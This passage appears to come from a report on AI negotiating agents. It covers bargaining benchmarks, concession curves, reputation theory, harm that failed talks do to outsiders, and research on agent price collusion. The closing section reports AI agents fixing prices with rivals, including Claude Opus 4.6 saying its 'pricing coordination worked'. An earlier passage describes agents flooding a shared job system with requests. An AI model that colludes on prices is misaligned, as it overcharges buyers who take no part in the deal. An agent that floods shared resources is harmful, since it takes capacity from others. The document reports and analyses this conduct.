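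*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) compared a new method for keeping models focused on a goal with the models' ordinary thinking mode. In bargaining over listed goods, models using the method opened lower than in the ordinary mode, by 3.74 percentage points of the listing price. The price then rose by 1.78 points more during the talks, but the agreed price was still 1.95 points lower. On an item listed at 300 dollars, that means opening about 11 dollars lower and paying about 6 dollars less. The same models also tried to persuade simulated people to donate money. Where the ordinary mode began by mentioning an amount under a dollar and the new method did not, donations averaged 16 to 21 cents higher under the new method.

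The bargaining comparison included only cases in which both versions reached a deal in all three attempts, so it left out any talks that a low opening ruined. An extreme opening can drive the other side away. If Ana's delegate asks 600 dollars for the bicycle, Ben may reasonably conclude that she would never come down to 300 and write to another seller, even though a deal was possible.

Suppose an opening of 290 reliably leads to a sale at 255, and raising the opening raises the final price by half as much. Opening at 330 would then bring 275, which raises Ana's surplus from 55 to 75. The higher opening is worth it only if the chance of driving Ben away is below 27%.

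In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, sellers did not seem to lose any deals by opening very high. Five models each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves, over the same 600 listings, 400 of which had a feasible deal. The seller always posted the first price. OpenAI's o3 opened at 3.04 times its walk-away point on average, while the other four opened at 1.97 to 2.14 times theirs. The table shows how each model did in the feasible cases. A model's share is the part of the joint welfare it took when a deal closed.

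| Model | Share as seller | Deals closed as seller | Share as buyer | Deals closed as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77% | 96% | 47% | 98% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73% | 92% | 45% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 95% | 34% | 94% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 58% | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 92% | 35% | 94% |

As a seller, o3 closed about as many deals as GPT-4.1 and took a much larger share. But the conditions made it easier for its opening offers to succeed. Every agent's prompt recommended aggressive opening offers, so buyers had reason to treat a high first price as normal. They could also look up past prices for the item and had up to ten rounds to bring the price down. Without these conditions, someone who sees a used bicycle advertised at three times a reasonable price will probably ignore it.

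### Concessions

Although o3 opened the highest, it also conceded the fastest of the five sellers, giving up 55% of its remaining surplus in an average round. A seller that opens high enough can still be asking for more after two concessions than one that concedes more slowly. Suppose a seller's walk-away point is 100 dollars. If it opens at 304 and concedes at o3's pace, its next two prices are about 192 and 141. If it opens at 205 and concedes at Gemini-2.5-Pro's slower 43%, they are about 160 and 134.

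As a buyer, o3 conceded the least, at 47% a round. Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded the most, at 67%, and took the smallest share, yet it closed the fewest deals. It was also the least patient buyer, with talks lasting 5.7 rounds on average, so it may have walked away from deals that its concessions had brought close.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, measured concessions by fitting a curve to each side's offers. They wanted one that could describe a negotiator who holds still, moves quickly and then holds still again, which the clock rule described earlier cannot do. Their curve is

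offer at turn *x* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape. The constant *d* is the middle of the negotiator's range of offers, *b* is half the width of that range, *a* sets how suddenly the offers change, and *c* sets when they change. Suppose Ana's delegate has *d* = 265, *b* = 25, *a* = −1 and *c* = −5. It asks for nearly 290 in each of the first three turns, then 284, 265 and 246, and it ends near 240.

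The researchers then calculate a rigidity index:

rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*|*T*)

*T* is the number of turns, and 1.32/|*a*| is the time between the two points where the curve bends most sharply. The negotiator makes about 58% of its total movement in that time, so the index is roughly the share of the talks that falls outside this burst of concessions. Over ten turns, Ana's delegate scores 0.87. If it spread its concessions out, with *a* = −0.2, it would score 0.34.

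The index doesn't measure firmness, or rigidity in the sense of failing to respond to new facts. It doesn't depend on *b*, so a delegate that drops its price in a single burst gets the same score whether the drop is 50 dollars or 5. A delegate that gradually lowers its price by a total of 5 dollars scores lower than either, although it gives up the least per turn.

Shah and colleagues applied these measures to the sale of a house in which the seller would take no less than 225,000 dollars and the buyer would pay no more than 235,000. They ran 100 negotiations for each of four small OpenAI models, with the same model on both sides, and compared the results with those of people in an earlier experiment.

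| Negotiators | Typical price (thousands) | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 230.0 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 228.5 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 225.0 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

By this index, nearly all the models were less rigid than people. The claim that models fix on extremes is based instead on their prices. Buyers running on each of the four models centred their offers on 225,000, the seller's walk-away point, and two of the models usually settled there, while people settled halfway.

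Another test gives better evidence of rigidity in the ordinary sense. The researchers told some sellers that their house was in great demand and others that there was a recession and they wanted to sell "come what may". When the prompts also described the house, three of the four models reached the same typical price whether the seller's position was strong or weak. The fourth, o4-mini, got more as the weak seller (235,000) than as the strong one (226,300).

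The prompts may explain some of this. The published buyer prompts give the same target price, 225,000, whether the buyer is strong or weak, and both seller prompts give the same asking price and minimum. The models may have responded mainly to these numbers and little to the story around them. This would fit the earlier findings that a numerical patience setting changed agents' results greatly, while the word "ruthless" made little difference in Project Swap.

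In the car negotiations, the agents often gave something up without getting anything back. When the two sides wanted different options for the vehicle model, interior, warranty or service, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred vehicle model or interior got almost the same price as those who kept it. Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's average score by 0.07 and lowered the seller's by 0.04, on a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal. Cosentino and colleagues found similar results with another model, DeepSeek-R1.

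In another test, each agent wrote down what it would give and what it wanted in return before every offer. This did not bring the deals closer to the best available trades. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%, a difference that could easily be chance in two groups of 100.

### Accepting and refusing

The seller's behavior in the house sale looks less like stubbornness. A seller that settles at 225,000 has accepted its walk-away price and gained nothing. The buyer kept to a target and the seller gave in, which produces an extreme price even if only one side is firm.

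The clearest evidence that models give way too easily comes from a chip-trading game in Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each of the other colours is worth between 10 cents and a dollar to each player, and players know only their own values. Players take turns proposing a swap of one colour for another, and the other two accept or refuse. There are nine proposals in all.

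The researchers had 216 people play for real money, then replayed the same starting positions with groups of three agents. Each group consisted of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, or "Bayesian" programs, which start with a probability for every value that the other players might place on a chip and revise the probabilities after each acceptance or refusal.

The Bayesian groups achieved 74 to 80% of the largest possible gain, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o achieved 54 to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42 to 45%. People usually proposed to swap about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often proposed trades that gained them little or lost them money, sometimes giving five chips for one. A player who gives five green chips for one blue chip loses at least $1.50, since the green chips are together worth $2.50 and no blue chip is worth more than a dollar.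 Other models accepted most of these offers. GPT-4o also tended to trade its chips away early and then lack them when a better offer came.

The Bayesian programs won while being tough only in the offers they made. They asked for more chips than they gave, and the other players often refused. They accepted any offer from others that left them better off, because the researchers had designed them to. This combination resembles o3's high openings and fast concessions.

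The game also doesn't measure how badly a generous model would do against a greedy one, because different types of model never played each other. In a group of three GPT-4o agents, whatever one gives away another receives, so the group loses little through generosity. Qian and colleagues suggest that people may become more aggressive once they learn they are dealing with agents that concede readily.

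The 15,000-negotiation tournament paired different models with each other and included 200 listings in which no deal was feasible. On those listings, the models rarely sold below their walk-away points. The worst seller, GPT-4.1, did so 2.3% of the time overall. When o3 was the buyer, though, GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of cases and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 9.5%, while o3 as the seller never did. A model that seems good at refusing bad deals may therefore not have faced a tough counterpart.

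Training can change how readily a model accepts an offer. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* also describes two versions of Qwen3 trained first on recorded negotiations and then with rewards in practice negotiations. Training on the recordings roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Training with rewards restored the number of deals but lost some of the extra surplus. According to the researchers, the reward did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal, so the models learned to close deals.

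### Tone

An MIT negotiation contest is the strongest evidence against ruthless agents, but it compared prompts rather than models, since all the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 120,000 negotiations between agents with prompts written by 253 people. Each agent negotiated with every other over the sale of a chair, a tenancy agreement and a job offer. The final version of the study covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

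The researchers had another model score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (e.g. friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (e.g. assertiveness and competitiveness). Warm agents closed more deals in all three cases. In the tenancy and job cases, which had several issues, they also earned more points overall. But in the deals they closed, they earned fewer points than colder agents. Dominant agents earned more points in the deals they closed but created less joint welfare. The researchers found no reliable link between dominance and the chance of reaching a deal.

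Warmth and dominance are separate qualities, so an agent can have both. One entrant prompted its agent to behave like a therapist, build rapport, and then use what it learned to get as much as possible. The agent did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. An agent called "The Art of the Deal" was told that fairness did not matter, "only winning". Its counterparts routinely walked away, and it also claimed little value.

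This contradicts o3's success less than it seems to. The tournament's prompts asked every agent to be professional, so o3 presumably stated its high prices politely. "The Art of the Deal" may have driven away its counterparts with its tone, its offers or both, and the published results do not separate them. MIT's agents also had an explicit reminder that they could walk away. According to Walsh, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay however badly the other behaves.

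Tough wording by itself seems to gain an agent little. Agents in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* turned flexible preferences into fixed limits in 2.9% of negotiations without a user and 17.4% with one. Doing this had a correlation of only 0.08 with how well they did, far weaker than the correlation for an aggressive opening offer. Judging firmness by an agent's language would miss most of what affects the price.

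### Which way to push

These results give some support to asking for more at the start, conceding steadily, and refusing anything below the walk-away point. They give less support to conceding slowly, since Gemini-2.5-Pro, as a seller, conceded more slowly than o3 and closed fewer deals. The case for high openings depends heavily on o3, and the contest of programmed agents described earlier shows how much a ranking can change with the opponents.

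The models in these tests are also old. The chip game used versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro from May 2024, and the house sale used small models. Some newer models seem to start from a firmer position. As described earlier, GPT-5 took the larger share from MBA students in talks about price, and Claude Opus 5.5 demanded more once it knew everyone's limits. A developer who tuned one of these newer models to correct for GPT-4o's generosity could make the newer model worse.

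### A test that separates the parts

A better test would let software control one part of the negotiation at a time. In some runs the model would choose its opening price, and in others the software would randomly assign it a moderate or very high one. The model would either choose the size of its concessions or follow a fixed schedule and write only the messages. It would either decide when to accept or follow a simple rule, such as accepting any offer better than the one it was about to make.

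Three openings, two ways of conceding and two ways of accepting make twelve versions. At 300 negotiations per version, each model would complete 3,600, including 1,200 with each opening, which is enough to detect a rise in lost deals from 20% to 25%. The prompts should not recommend aggressive openings, as those in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* did, or reaching a deal, as those of Cosentino and colleagues did. Some cases should have no feasible deal, and a failed negotiation should count as zero surplus instead of being left out of the average.

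The counterparts matter as much as the versions. *TERMS-Bench* already varies at random how harshly its simulated buyer opens, but only as background variation. Recording how harsh each opening was would show whether a model concedes more to a harsh one. Some counterparts should also be people bargaining with their own money. Testing the three openings on people would take roughly 3,300 negotiations, about twice the 1,550 that MIT had collected between people and agents when Vaccaro and colleagues wrote their first analysis.

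If a model earned less when it decided for itself which offers to accept, with the same openings and concessions, evaluations should reward it for refusing more offers. If people walked away after a high opening much more often than other models did, tournaments between models would overstate what aggressive openings earn, and developers would have to set openings by how people respond.

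## Whether a reputation for toughness pays over millions of deals

Ana is selling one bicycle, so if her delegate loses the sale by holding out, she gets no later benefit from its toughness. But the AI model behind the delegate may bargain millions of times under one name. If buyers hear that it never drops its price at the last minute, they may stop waiting for a discount.

Suppose a delegate normally earns 50 points from a deal. It decides to hold out and loses its first three deals, giving up 150 points. After that, counterparts know it holds out and give it 20 more points per deal, so it recovers the loss in eight talks. Over a hundred talks, it earns 6,790 points instead of 5,000, and over a million, the three lost deals hardly matter.

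This sum assumes that later counterparts learn about the refusals, expect more refusals, and have no better alternative. The theory of reputation mostly concerns the second assumption.

### How a small doubt deters

The game theorist Reinhard Selten described a puzzle about a chain store with branches in many towns. In one town after another, a rival decides whether to open a shop, and the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts both. In the last town, there is nobody left to scare off, so the chain will share. The rival in the second-last town can work this out, so it knows that a fight there would deter nobody. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so the chain never fights. This is a puzzle because it seems sensible to fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

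*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) solved the puzzle by assuming that rivals see a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain then has reason to fight as if it enjoyed them, because a single failure to fight would reveal that it doesn't and bring in every later rival. If a rival gains as much from sharing a market as it loses in a price war, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to keep rivals out while more than ten towns remain, so the ordinary chain rarely has to fight.

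An ordinary chain is less likely to keep up the pretence of toughness near the end. If rivals start with a 10% estimate that the chain is tough, the first to open a shop is the third from last. By Kreps and Wilson's formula, an ordinary chain then fights one time in three, and if it does, the remaining rivals raise their estimate to 25%.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, calculated the most challenges a chain that always fights would face if every rival could earn elsewhere at least three quarters of what an unopposed shop would bring. If rivals think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is committed to fighting, at most 4 of them will challenge it, however many towns there are. At one in a million the limit is 9, and at one in a billion it is 14. By the same formula, if the rivals' alternatives were worth only a quarter as much as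 an unopposed shop, the limit at one in a thousand would be 24.

Milgrom and Roberts also found that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it, which is the main reason to think it matters for an AI model. Their real-world examples are less conclusive. Shipping lines once used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, but Milgrom and Roberts say it is hard to tell whether the aim was to deter others.

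### The least a patient bargainer can earn

These results depend on a particular kind of doubt. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved something more general. Their theorem gives a minimum for what a patient player earns, whatever other kinds of player the counterparts think possible. It has four conditions:

- One side plays again and again, and cares about later rounds almost as much as the current one.
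- Each counterpart cares only about its own round, and can see what happened in earlier ones.
- Counterparts think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always uses the strategy it would most like to commit to.
- Past play reveals that strategy. The result is weaker when players move in turn, because two different strategies can look the same.

The last condition often fails in a sale. If Ben pays the asking price, nobody finds out whether the delegate would have refused a lower offer.

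Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, writes the minimum like this:

average payoff ≥ *δ*^*K* × *S* + (1 − *δ*^*K*) × *L*

Here *S* is what the player would earn if everyone knew its commitment, and *L* is the least it can earn in a round while keeping that commitment. The number *δ* is the weight it gives each round relative to the one before, and *K* is the largest number of rounds in which counterparts can respond differently than they would to a known commitment.

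The earlier game of hidden commitments, in which a firm delegate gets 70 points or nothing, shows how *K* is derived. A counterpart in that game holds out only if it thinks the chance that the delegate is firm is 40% or less. If the delegate turns out to be firm, the talks fail, and the next counterpart multiplies its estimate of the chance that the delegate is always firm by at least 2.5 (1/0.4). If that estimate starts at one in a thousand, seven failed talks raise it to at least 61%. An eighth would raise it above 100%, so at most seven talks can fail.

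If all the failures come first, we can calculate how long the delegate takes to recover. The table compares the delegate's result with the 42 points each side expected when the two met only once.

| Initial chance that the delegate is always firm | Most talks that can fail | Talks needed to average 42 points |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 7 | 18 |
| One in a million | 15 | 38 |
| One in a billion | 22 | 55 |

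The average the delegate is sure of getting depends heavily on its patience, *δ*. With seven failures, that average is about 65 points when *δ* = 0.99 but only about 33 when *δ* = 0.9, which is less than the delegate could expect without a reputation. A model that closes thousands of deals a day would easily be patient enough.

### When both sides may be unbending

In the chain-store models, only one side has a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson also considered a single rival that meets the chain repeatedly and may itself be unbending. The two then fight a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will give up first.

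Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, applied this to bargaining. Each side names the share it wants, and each may be a type that never accepts less. An ordinary bargainer can imitate such a type. If the demands are incompatible, both sides wait, and at any moment either may give in. Side 1 gives in at the rate

*r*₂(1 − *a*₁) / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1)

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two demands and *r*₂ is the rate at which delay costs side 2. At this rate side 2 gains nothing on average by waiting a little longer and loses nothing either.

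Suppose both sides demand 70 of 100 points, and delay takes about 10% off the value of a deal each day. Each side then gives in at a rate of 7.5% a day, and they take nearly a week on average to agree. If the two sides have equally strong reputations for toughness, delay uses up 40 points on average, and each side expects 30, the same as if it had given in immediately.

A difference in reputation changes the result a lot. Suppose one side has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being unbending and the other has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Under the theory, the less feared side then gives way at once 90% of the time. The more feared side expects 66 points, and the other still expects 30. So a delegate needs to be more feared than its counterpart to benefit.

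When the chance of a truly unbending type approaches zero and bargainers can imitate many demands, the delay disappears. The shares then depend on patience, and a side that loses half as much from waiting as the other gets twice as much.

All these models assume that people revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Real bargainers may not do this, and they may also care about fairness, as the modest demands in the Jena experiment suggest.

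### What a counterpart can find out

Ben may not know which model he is dealing with. A marketplace might show him only Ana's name, and a soft agent could claim to be the tough one. Even if he knows the model, he may not have heard about its previous negotiations.

In the example that opened this section, suppose only some of the later counterparts know the delegate's reputation and give it 20 points more. The others hold out as the first three did, and the delegate loses a 50-point deal with each. Holding out then benefits the delegate only if more than five in seven counterparts, about 71%, know its reputation.

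A refusal is also hard to interpret. If Ana's delegate turns down 240 dollars, it may be posturing, or the shop may have offered her 250. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, describes what happens when others observe a player's actions only imperfectly. Once counterparts firmly expect toughness, the player gains by giving way now and then, because they barely notice. Over a long enough time, these lapses wear the reputation away.

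Replacing the player can restore the effect, according to Wolitzky. If there is always a small chance that a new type has taken over, counterparts never become certain that the player is ordinary, so the player always has a reason to prove itself again. Developers replace their models often, so each new version might have to lose a few deals to show that it is as firm as the last. Losing seven or even 22 deals each time would be a small loss. The reputation would then belong to the product name rather than to any one model. The reading notes *Kreps (1990)* (2016) attribute this idea to Kreps's later work on companies.

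A reputation for softness probably spreads more easily than one for toughness. A buyer who gets 10 dollars off by inventing a rival offer can post the trick online, and it will probably work on every copy of the model. Over a million sales, it could cost the sellers up to 10 million dollars. The model can close this gap by not rewarding lies, without having to be tougher than its counterparts.

The 2025 and 2026 tests of AI negotiators described earlier scored each negotiation separately. None measured whether an agent's past refusals change what the next counterpart offers.

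### Whose deals pay for it

A human negotiator who loses three deals to build a reputation usually benefits later, but when an AI model does this, three of its users lose their deals and other people gain. Ana, who has one bicycle to sell, would be permanently 50 points worse off. Unless she had agreed to this, her delegate would be breaking its duty to her. The developer could compensate the users who lost out from later gains, but would need to know which deals had failed for this reason.

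Users also affect one another through the instructions they give. Suppose counterparts can see which model they face but not what its user told it. In the game above, if 45% of the model's users ask for firmness, which is over the 40% threshold, every counterpart gives way, and firm users earn 70 points each while flexible ones earn 50. If only 35% ask for it, every counterpart holds out, and firm users earn nothing while flexible ones earn 30.

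Each state tends to reinforce itself. In the first, a flexible user would gain by becoming firm, and in the second, a firm user would gain by becoming flexible. A seller in a hurry therefore benefits from other people's toughness, but that benefit disappears for everyone if too many sellers are like her. Ana's choice would matter little, but the developer's default, which applies to everyone who gives no instruction, could determine which state the market ends up in.

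### Copies, rivals and buyers who leave

The theorem about patient players assumes short-lived counterparts. Ben buys one bicycle, but if he sends a delegate, the model behind it may bargain as often as Ana's. Wolitzky explains that the guarantee can then fail, because each side can wait as long as the other. In one example, two equally patient players want the same outcome and each may be committed to it, yet in one equilibrium both earn almost nothing.

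If Ana and Ben use the same model, neither side has a tougher reputation. By Abreu and Gul's arithmetic, each expects 30 points, compared with 50 from an even split. If the model gets 70 points against everyone else, it averages more than 50 only when fewer than half of its counterparts also use it. A developer could tell its agents to split the difference when they meet each other, but other agents would then have a reason to pretend to be copies of the same model.

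Counterparts can also avoid a tough delegate. This is the most important difference between bargaining and the chain-store story, in which the chain wants its rivals to go elsewhere, while Ana needs Ben to stay and buy. If a tough reputation brings 70 points instead of 50 from each buyer who comes, it lowers the total once more than two in seven buyers, about 29%, stay away. A buyer who could get 40 points from another seller will also refuse a demand for 70, because it leaves him only 30.

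*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) analyses games that a player's actions can end early and for good. The game may end before the long-lived player has played enough rounds to build a reputation, in which case its early losses matter a great deal. A popular AI model will not run out of buyers in general, but it could for one kind of item or in one small town.

A marketplace could test which effect is larger. It would randomly assign buyers facing the same firm delegate to see nothing about the model, only its name, or its name and how often it had lowered its price after refusing an offer. Researchers would record how many buyers opened talks, what they first offered and how much the seller earned per listing. They would measure earnings per listing because buyers who leave after reading the record never appear in negotiation logs. If buyers who saw the record offered more and sellers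 earned more per listing, a reputation for toughness would be paying off. The marketplace would then need to repeat the trial with buyers' agents that had records of their own, because theory gives the least reason to expect a gain there.

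## Who pays when talks fail

If Ana's delegate and Ben fail to agree on the sale, only Ana and Ben lose. Other failed talks hurt people who took no part in them, such as the passengers when a pay dispute stops the buses. Economists call this kind of loss, a *spillover cost*, an externality. A principal deciding how firm its delegate should be has no selfish reason to count it.

### Counting the passengers

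In the earlier example, a seller names one final price for an item worth nothing to the seller and anywhere from 0 to 100 to the buyer. Suppose the item is a spare part for a bus. Each time the sale fails, the bus stays in the garage and its passengers lose a total of 20.

| Final price | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Passengers' average loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
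| 30 | 21 | 24.5 | 6 | 39.5 |
| 40 | 24 | 18 | 8 | 34 |
| 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 10 | 27.5 |

The seller earns the most at 50, where the total is 27.5. If the city charged the seller 20 for every failed sale, the seller would ask 40 instead. At that price, asking a dollar more would bring in 60 cents on average from buyers who still accept, and it would cost 40 cents in lost sales and 20 cents in charges. The seller's gain before the charge falls only from 25 to 24, and the total rises to 34. (It would be higher still at lower prices, but the seller doesn't count the buyer's losses.)

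Cutting the price from 50 to 49 costs the seller one cent and gives the buyer about 50 cents and the passengers 20. The seller loses so little because, near 50, the extra money from a slightly higher price almost cancels out the sales it loses. The buyer and the passengers have no such offsetting loss. Each further cut costs the seller more relative to what the others gain. Going from 50 to 40 costs the seller 1 and helps the others by 7.5, while going from 10 to 0 costs the seller 9 and helps them by 11.5.

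This argument holds only if the seller is unsure what the buyer will pay. If the seller knew the buyer's limit was exactly $80, cutting the price from $80 to $79 would lose the seller a dollar without saving a sale.

### The race between principals

The problem is harder when both principals can choose their delegates. In the earlier example of delegates that concede on a schedule, both sides had reason to choose the slower schedule, which delayed the deal by about four days and cost each of them 9. If the buses stand idle until there is a deal and passengers lose 5 a day, the delay costs passengers about 20, more than the principals' combined loss of 18.

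Neither side can easily stop this alone, because a principal who goes back to the faster schedule while the other stays slow does even worse. Small cuts in firmness may do a principal little harm, but a large one helps only if the other side makes it too, as in the game between firm and flexible delegates.

Liang and Xu found signs of the temptation when they tested language models. Agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. Under the patience settings in the prompts, that delay used up 21 to 34% of the possible surplus. Those settings largely determined how the surplus was split, so each principal has a reason to raise its own agent's patience. But the researchers chose the settings themselves, so the experiment does not show how far two rivals would raise them. They also describe the loss from delay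 as a stress test. Software can exchange three offers in seconds, and outsiders suffer only if the agents hold out for days or a person has to approve each round.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows a race of this kind without any bargaining. Agents managed queues of jobs for a computer system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. Each tried to get its own jobs through by repeating its requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

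Delegation doesn't always start a race. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, a 2021 paper, reports the opposite effect. In its experiment, people chose one of five programs to play for them in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. They saw how each program behaved but not labels such as "cooperative". However, the players in such a game bear the loss themselves if the group fails, while the passengers have no delegate in the talks.

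### What human disputes have cost outsiders

The clearest measurements come from strikes. *Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) examines nurses' strikes in New York State. Among patients admitted during a strike, deaths in hospital were 18.3% higher and readmissions within 30 days 5.7% higher.

Gruber and Kleiner (2010), in the working-paper version of *Do Strikes Kill?*, explain the design in detail and give slightly larger estimates. They studied 50 strikes at 43 hospitals between 1983 and 2004. They compared deaths during each strike with deaths at the same hospital in the rest of the year and at other hospitals in the region. The normal death rate within ten days of admission was 1.86%, and strikes added 0.36 percentage points. Over the 38,228 patients admitted during strikes, that is about 138 extra deaths, or nearly three per strike.

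Fewer people went to hospital during a strike, but there was little sign that the healthier ones had stayed away. The patients who came were much like those at other times in age, illness, income and insurance. Hiring replacement nurses made little difference. In the 13 strikes where hospitals reportedly hired them, the death rate rose by 0.31 percentage points, against 0.35 in the others.

Most of the strikes were about pay, and sometimes the gap between the two sides was small. In 1999 the nurses at Central Suffolk Hospital on Long Island asked for raises of 3% a year and management offered 2%. They also disagreed about back pay, staffing and job security. After a 17-day strike they settled on 2.5%, with some back pay. We can't tell from this how many of the 50 strikes a softer negotiator would have prevented. The estimates leave out deaths after patients went home, and any later benefit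 to patients if unions win better staffing.

A labour dispute can harm outsiders even after the strike ends. In 1994 the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone demanded rotating 12-hour shifts and 30% lower pay for new workers. Workers at its plant in Decatur, Illinois, went on strike that July, and the company replaced many of them. The two sides did not sign a contract until December 1996. *Strikes, Scabs, and Tread Separations* (Krueger and Mas, 2004) found that the dispute closely coincided with lower quality at the plant.

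The figures come from the working-paper version of Krueger and Mas (2002), which compared tyres made in Decatur during the dispute with tyres made there in other years and at plants in Canada and North Carolina. Other things equal, claims for damage or injury were 339% higher for the tyres made during the dispute. Krueger and Mas estimate that the excess defects killed more than 40 people. Tyres from the dispute also burst sooner in the company's own laboratory tests, so drivers and hot roads don't explain the pattern.

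Inexperienced replacement workers seem to explain only some of the defects. Defects were most common in early 1994, when the company made its demands, and again in late 1995 and early 1996, when replacements and returning strikers worked side by side. Much of the harm therefore arose while people were at work, some of it before the strike began. The company's market value fell from 16.7 to 7.5 billion dollars in the four months after it recalled the tyres, but that was in 2000, six years after its negotiators made their demands.

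This evidence comes from one company, which researchers could study only because its tyres had failed badly. Other stoppages do much less harm. *The Causes and Consequences of U.S. Teacher Strikes*, by Lyon, Kraft and Steinberg, examined 772 strikes between 2007 and 2023 and found little evidence of sizable effects on pupils' achievement up to five years later, though strikes of ten days or more lowered maths results for a while. Teachers' pay rose by 8% on average and classes had slightly more teachers per pupil, so some outsiders may have gained.

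### Making the delegates count the cost

The most direct remedy is to charge for failed talks, but who pays the charge can affect the price. Suppose a failed sale between Ana and Ben cost outsiders 20 dollars and Ana alone had to pay. She would then accept as little as 180, and if the two split the difference, the price would drop from 250 to 240. Charging each of them 10 leaves the price at 250. The charge also has to match the harm. A total charge of 20 leads Ana and Ben to agree even when Ben will pay only 190. That sale costs them 10 between them and saves outsiders 20. A much larger charge would push Ana into sales that cost her more than they save anyone else.

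A charge on a strike would also penalise workers for using a legal right. Arbitration, where a neutral person sets the terms if talks fail, avoids that penalty but takes away the right to hold out. An arbitrator who split the difference at Central Suffolk would have set 2.5% without any strike. But if both sides had expected this, each would have had reason to exaggerate, as with the midpoint arbiter described earlier. Final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses for some players' salaries, removes much of that incentive because the arbitrator must choose one side's offer unchanged. Arbitration suits parties who have to go on dealing with each other, but it doesn't suit Ben's case, because nobody can reasonably order him to buy a bicycle.

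Default terms keep a service running while talks continue. A hospital and its nurses might agree in advance that the old contract applies until they sign a new one. But the side that prefers the default has less reason to settle. The Central Suffolk nurses had worked for six months without a contract before they walked out. American law also tries to limit harm by requiring health-care unions to give ten days' notice of a strike, yet deaths rose in New York even with this notice. Krueger and Mas suggest extra safety inspections of goods made during a dispute, which would protect the public without affecting the bargaining.

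An evaluation could count the harm to outsiders without any change in the law. If it subtracted 20 for each failed sale of the bus part, a delegate asking 40 would score 16 and one asking 50 would score 15, so developers would prefer the first. The seller would then lose only 1 on average, whereas actually being charged 20 for each failed sale would cost the seller 9. In this example, the seller would gain little by switching to a rival developer's firmer agent. Where both sides can choose firmer delegates, the gain from switching is larger, and a score that only one developer uses may not last.

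### When agreement is the harm

All of these remedies assume that outsiders want a deal. If two sellers compete for the same buyer, and the item is worth nothing to either of them, they will undercut each other until the price is close to 0. If their delegates agree to ask 50 instead, the sellers share an average gain of 25 and the buyer loses 37.5. An evaluation that counted only the two delegates' results would score this agreement highly, and one that penalised failed talks would mark them down for failing to fix the price.

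Groups of AI agents collude readily. In Anthropic's tests, between three and eight agents sold the same goods at the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a report by Andon Labs, which runs a simulated vending-machine business as a test for AI models. In that test, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

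How much buyers pay depends on who the sellers are. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 agents set prices repeatedly, with prompts telling them to maximise profit over either a long period ("patient") or a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
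| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Patience wins a delegate a better share from its counterpart, but it also helps sellers keep prices high together. A developer who made every agent more patient could therefore hurt outsiders through both longer disputes and higher prices. Two sellers with unequal data or different time horizons colluded less, but a difference in model size hardly mattered, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

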